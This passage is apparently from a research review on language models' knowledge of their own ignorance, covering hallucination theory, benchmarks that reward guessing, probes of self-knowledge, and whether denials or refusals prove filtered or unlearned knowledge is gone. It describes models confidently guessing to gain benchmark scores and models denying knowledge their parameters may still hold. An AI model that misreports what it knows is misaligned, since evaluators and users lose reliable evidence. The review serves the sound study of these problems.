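Mason and Anand also prove that a model can't be honest in every possible world if its reply depends only on the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model must give the conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the study exists, and decline with a probability of at least 1 − ε if it doesn't, where ε is a small allowance for error. No model can do both if ε is below one half, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

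The proof is correct, but it keeps the model the same while changing the world. A model trained in a world where the study exists may have been trained on text about it, and would then have different parameters. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a model that can detect what it has learned. It doesn't explain inverted confidence either. If models were consistently more confident in their fabrications, a user could reverse the scores, which would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72.

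### Do models act on their confidence?

A model's confidence can affect its behaviour even when that confidence is a poor predictor of whether the model is right. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7 percent right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions and got 69.1 percent of the rest right. Its answer probabilities from the first round were a much better predictor of when it would abstain than the difficulty of the question was. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was 77 percent.

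To test whether confidence caused this behaviour, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then used that difference to push the model towards high or low confidence. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference wasn't simply between right and wrong answers. Pushing towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5 percent of new questions, and pushing towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0 percent.

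GPT-4o could have made much better use of its confidence to decide which questions to answer. If its AUROC on these questions was 0.90, as it was on the separate calibration set, then by answering only the 43 percent where it was most confident, it would have got at least 81 percent of those right, instead of 69 percent.

Gemma's confidence was less informative to begin with. A probe reading its activations just before it answered predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. All four models also relied partly on the confidence they would state if asked, although this predicted correctness less well than their answer probabilities did.

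How often a model abstains also depends on how cautious it is. The four models abstained on between 27 and 82 percent of the questions after a prompt warned them that some might have no correct answer. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4 percent, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. So neither a refusal nor a low abstention rate proves whether a model has the knowledge.

### This model's knowledge, or the question's difficulty?

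A probe can predict a model's mistakes without detecting anything about what that model knows. Questions about obscure people are hard for most models, so a probe could do well just by detecting that the person is obscure.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activity contains private information about what it knows, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict from a model's own activity whether it would answer a question correctly. They trained other probes to predict whether the first model would be correct from a different model's activity when it read the question. If the first model's activity contains private information, the probe trained on it should predict more accurately.

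On the full sets of questions, it had no consistent advantage. This isn't surprising, since the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions. Predicting when one model will fail is nearly as good as predicting when the other will.

The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the probe that read the model's own activity now did slightly better. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage for the original three models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The advantage grew in deeper layers, which would fit a signal that comes from retrieving a fact. There was no advantage in mathematics, where difficulty probably depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

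The published differences imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on all the factual questions, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 on those where the models disagreed. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers trained the probes on all the questions, and the ones models disagree on tend to be borderline. But the drop still suggests that most of what the probes had learned would apply to any similar model.

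Much of the probes' advantage over chance came from the subject of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54 and 75 percent of that advantage, so a probe can do fairly well without the full question. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found that two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were no better at predicting whether their own answers were correct than whether each other's were.

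This is a particular problem for filtered models, because a filter makes a model fail on questions that similar models can answer, and the probes did worst on such questions. If a question contains a well-known name, a probe trained on an ordinary model could wrongly predict that the filtered model will answer correctly.

Removing a whole subject should be easier to handle, because a developer could train a new probe on the filtered model to learn that the model usually fails on questions about that subject. If the filter removed only a few facts about familiar people or things, the probe would need to detect which facts were missing, and the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found suggests it would often fail.

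## Can a model be made a reliable judge of what it does not know?

Training can make a model admit ignorance reliably only if the model has some internal signal of what it knows and learns to act on that signal. For individual facts, the signal seems weak. Learning theory also suggests that pretraining leads models to make things up even when all the training text is true, and that guessing then raises their scores on the usual tests.

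### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated base model, meaning one that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, must state falsehoods at a certain minimum rate. The result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the text. Their example is that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

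Suppose the training text contains a million posts about people's lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. The argument then goes as follows:

1. About half of all new posts will describe a lunch that is missing from the training text. To see why, pick any post from the collection. The chance that its lunch appears nowhere else is one half, and a new post is much like one picked at random. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
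2. A model that matches real text must also describe unseen lunches about half the time. A vaguer model could be calibrated too, but it would make up even more.
3. The model can't tell which unseen lunches really happened, and there are far more false possibilities than true ones. Nearly all the unseen lunches it describes are therefore false.

So about half of the model's statements about lunches will be false. More generally, let s be the share of documents whose fact appears only once, and n the number of documents. Then, with at least 99 percent probability,

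error rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million documents, the last term is less than one percentage point.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the world doesn't change. It also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. The last assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and make fewer errors.

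The result therefore doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in several places, so there is no statistical reason that a model must invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible reason models do so anyway.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They started from an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. When there are many possible wrong answers and the model is calibrated, they proved that

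rate of false answers ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a model can't tell the right date from a wrong one. In a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, it would misjudge about half, so nearly all the birthdays it gives for such people will be wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a learning method with an error rate close to this minimum, so the minimum can't be much higher.

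"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, a fine-tuned open model. The model was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

These errors aren't inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that stores answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never make anything up. But it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because people rarely write "I don't know" where a fact should go. Fine-tuning can make a model say "I don't know" more often, but it also makes the model somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

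The theory doesn't fit filtered models well. The theorem concerns text that resembles the training text. Filtering out medicine leaves training text that hardly mentions it, but users will still ask medical questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when questions differ from the training text, but they don't calculate how many more.

Several earlier studies found that the rarer a concept was in a model's training data, the more likely the model was to make things up about it. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that don't exist, cites these studies and found that models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare ones. Filtering the training data to make a subject rare could therefore make the model fabricate more about it, unless the developer also trains the model to decline.

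### Tests that reward guessing

Developers can fine-tune a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give them little reason to. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that never declines will therefore outscore one with the same knowledge that declines whenever it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer with made-up details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers for fine-tuning often prefer confident ones, so training on their ratings can also encourage confident guessing.

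The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with a chance c of being right then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows what a model that is 60 percent sure can expect.

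| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper lists the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some school exams and hallucination tests already subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because an extra hallucination test has little influence when all the others reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does could each score best, depending on the unstated penalty.

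They explain why developers might tolerate guessing, but they didn't test whether models trained under the new rule would guess less. And if a model has no signal of which questions it can answer, the rule can't supply one. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions. Unless it can tell which ones, its best strategy at a threshold of 0.75 is to decline them all, which earns zero.

### How often current models guess

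Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. It covers more than 40 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, which is equivalent to setting the threshold t at 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

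The company also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

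A single model's hallucination rate can differ between settings. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 percent on its medium setting. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters is in third place, at 8 percent. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 percent. The next table gives the same calculation for two models from Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboards, which used easier questions. All figures are percentages, and rounding makes the last two columns approximate.

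| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

The two Claude models declined or gave partial answers about equally often. The newer one seems to have a lower hallucination rate because it answers more questions correctly, not because it is more likely to decline when it lacks the answer. Accuracy alone can mislead. GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on accuracy at the time, but its net score was only 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 with slightly fewer right answers.

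A high hallucination rate may not matter much in ordinary use if the model knows nearly everything. When Fable 5.2 gives a full answer, it is right about 87 percent of the time. But if a developer has successfully removed a subject from a model, the model can answer almost no questions about that subject correctly. A model with a hallucination rate of 59 percent would make up answers to about 59 of every 100 such questions, assuming it guessed as readily on them as on the benchmark.

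### When a model learns new facts

When developers update a model after pretraining, its knowledge can change without a matching change in its judgement of that knowledge. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* by asking models whether they could answer a question correctly, then checking their answers. They measured a model's feeling of knowing as the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

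A model can misjudge its own knowledge in two ways. Fu and colleagues call it an illusion when the model claims it will be right and is then wrong, and an omission when the model denies knowing an answer it would have got right.

The researchers trained seven models on 5,000 trivia questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Six were versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the seventh was Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by 2 to 12 percentage points in all seven models, but the AUROC of their self-judgement fell in six of them.

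The largest fall was in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 0.739 to 0.519, which is barely better than guessing. The other five falls were between 0.016 and 0.042, small enough that random variation could explain some of them, and the two smallest models had started close to 0.5. All six scores fell, which is more convincing than the size of most of the changes.

The damage also depended on how the researchers trained the model. In another set-up, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.592. In the main comparison, heavier training lowered its AUROC from 0.688 to 0.519 and its accuracy on new questions from 67 to 55 percent. Three repeat runs with somewhat different settings averaged an AUROC of 0.627, so the main comparison probably overstates the harm.

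Fu and colleagues scrambled the name in a question put to Qwen models, then restored the original activity one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the model's yes-or-no judgement. Later layers, around two thirds of the way through the model, did so most strongly. Earlier work with a similar method had located stored facts around one third of the way through. Training on facts also changed the early and middle layers most, while training on judgements mainly changed the late ones. A model could therefore learn new facts while the part that judges them stays tuned to the old ones. Fu and colleagues caution that the locations depend on the prompt and the method.

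After teaching the models the new facts, the researchers repaired the damage to their self-judgement by training them to predict whether their own answers would be right. In all seven models, the AUROC rose above its original level, by between 0.020 and 0.248, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. The same training failed on two older Llama 2 models, which learned the answers, but their AUROC stayed at 0.5.

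A good AUROC doesn't guarantee sensible yes-or-no answers. In the separate set-up, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.833 after training on judgements, yet it classed as known 82 percent of the questions it got wrong. It ranked the questions well but answered "yes" far too often, so a developer would also have to adjust the threshold at which it declines.

### Training the judgement along with the knowledge

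Fu and colleagues then designed a method that trains knowledge and judgement through separate sets of add-on parameters. It has three stages:

- **Correcting the model's own answers.** The model writes several answers to each question. If one says that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the researchers replace only her name with Jane Austen's, and train the model on only the corrected words. This changes less of the model's behaviour than training on a standard set of answers. They save copies of the model as it learns.
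- **Judging a changing model.** They train the judgement on all the saved copies. The right response to "Can you answer this question correctly?" may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one. The judgement therefore can't succeed by memorising which questions are hard, and has to respond to what the current copy knows.
- **Acting on the judgement.** In reinforcement learning, the model reasons briefly, says yes or no, and then either answers or explains why it can't. A correct answer after a justified "yes" earns 2 points, while a wrong answer to a question beyond the model costs 2. A justified "no" with a good explanation earns 0.5, and a needless "no" costs 1.

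Ignoring small bonuses for format, these rewards favour answering whenever the chance of being right is above about 45 percent. That threshold is fairly low, which may be one reason the finished model still claimed to know more than it did. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on new trivia questions.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Claimed to know, but was wrong | Denied knowing, but was right |
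|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After correcting answers | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After training the judgement | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The fourth column gives percentages of the questions the model got wrong, and the last column gives percentages of those it got right. Even the gentler way of teaching facts made the model worse at judging what it knew, and most of the recovery came from training that judgement directly. In the end, the model still claimed to know the answer to 43 percent of the questions it got wrong.

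The new judgement training's advantage over existing methods is narrower than it appears in the table, because the training matters mainly after an update. Without any update, the existing method EliCal gave the original model an AUROC of 0.810, although its accuracy fell to 62 percent. When both methods started from the same updated model, EliCal reached only 0.618, compared with 0.770 for the new training.

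The researchers taught the model three batches of facts in turn. When they trained its self-judgement only after the first batch, the AUROC of that judgement fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and by the end it marked as known 75 percent of the questions the model got wrong. When they retrained it after each batch, its AUROC stayed at about 0.80 and that share was 20 percent. A developer who relies on a model's self-judgement should therefore retrain and retest it after every update.

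It is less clear how far the improvement carries over to other questions. Without further training, the finished model's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the original model's on three other sets of questions. But when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on one of those sets, Natural Questions, the resulting model's AUROC was only 0.647, compared with 0.629 for the original. All the factual tests used questions with short answers.

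These experiments added knowledge, and nobody has shown that the method works when a developer removes knowledge instead. Its central idea could carry over, since unlearning also produces a series of models with changing knowledge. A developer could save copies of the model during unlearning and use them to train the judgement to detect when the model can no longer answer. But if unlearning only hides the facts, this would teach the model to report what it can currently say rather than what its parameters still hold.

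### Teaching filtered models to refuse

A developer who has removed a whole subject could train the model to refuse every question on it, which avoids having to judge each fact. This might be harder for a filtered model, which has to recognise a subject it was never taught. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained each of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and to answer ordinary requests normally. They then tried each model on new examples of both.

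| Treatment of medical text in pretraining | Refusal of health questions | Refusal of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Low |
| Removal of medical tokens | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Loss masking of medical tokens | Slightly below the baseline | Low |
| Document filtering | Little higher than for ordinary requests | Nearly as high as for health questions |

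Only token removal made refusal clearly easier to teach. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model could learn a simple distinction between words it had trained on and words it hadn't. Recognising toxic language is different because the individual words are familiar and only their use is harmful. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity.

This explanation fits token removal well, but it doesn't explain why document filtering did worse than no filtering. Perhaps the scattered medical remarks that survived document filtering made medical words familiar without teaching the model enough to recognise medicine as a subject, but the experiment didn't test this.

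The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the filtered models told medical tokens from others almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model, and the small gap narrowed as the models grew. But the filtered models' classifiers struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. If a model mainly detects that something is unfamiliar, its internal activity will be much the same for two unfamiliar subjects.

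This limits what a developer can do with refusals. A company might want its model to decline questions about infectious disease but refer people with neurological symptoms to a doctor. A model that had lost both subjects might not be able to apply different rules to them. Rathi and Radford tested this only with classifiers and did not try to train separate responses. The broad distinction is enough if the aim is to refuse everything in the missing subject.

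The problem is harder when a filter leaves most of a subject in the training data, because familiar words in a question could lead the model to answer even when it lacks the facts, as familiar names do.

### Does a denial show that the knowledge is gone?

Asking a model what it knows would be a convenient way for a developer to check a filter or an unlearning method. But a denial is evidence that the knowledge is absent only if a model without the knowledge is more likely to deny having it than a model with it. We can estimate how much more likely from the figures in Fu and colleagues, for models that nobody had trained to hide anything.

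| Original model | Denied knowing when wrong | Denied knowing when right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 68% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38% | 8% | 4.8 |

Suppose we think there is an even chance that a model can answer a question. If the smaller model denies knowing the answer, the chance that it can't answer rises from 50 to only 58 percent. A denial from the larger model raises it to 83 percent, which is useful but far from proof. Training can make denials almost uninformative. After the smallest Qwen model learned new trivia in the separate set-up, it denied knowing 99 percent of the answers it got right.

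These estimates are also generous, because a wrong answer is counted as missing knowledge. The model may only have failed to retrieve the knowledge, especially after unlearning.

It is easy to change whether a model denies knowing something without changing what it knows. When Fu and colleagues put a few unrelated words before each question, the trained judgement's average score fell from 0.60 to 0.18, while the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 41 to 42 percent. Related but false sentences raised the score to 0.77, and accuracy fell slightly. A change of prompt could therefore make an unlearning method appear to succeed or fail while the model's knowledge stayed the same.

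A model's claim to know something can also mislead. The researchers looked at 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. The average score for its judgement that it knew the answer was 0.41 where its wrong answers varied most, and 0.81 where it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. A model trained on false documents until it consistently gave one wrong answer might therefore claim to know the subject even if it no longer knew the correct answer.

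Refusals are also a poor measure of what a model knows. Rathi and Radford taught the unfiltered model to refuse some health questions without removing any of its medical knowledge. Their loss-masked model, which had learned much less medicine, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Anyone who judged the filters by refusals alone would have concluded that loss masking had achieved nothing.

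A developer who measured success by a model's denials would also create a bad incentive, much like the one Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests. Methods that teach a model to deny knowledge would score as well as methods that remove that knowledge, and would usually take less work.

Developers therefore still need to test what a model knows without relying on its output about its own knowledge. They can do this by comparing the probabilities it gives to true and false answers and by measuring how much further training it needs to answer correctly.

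Self-reports can still help a developer decide what to test first. If a model claims to know something it shouldn't, the developer can ask for the answer and check it. But the developer also needs to test the questions the model says it can't answer.
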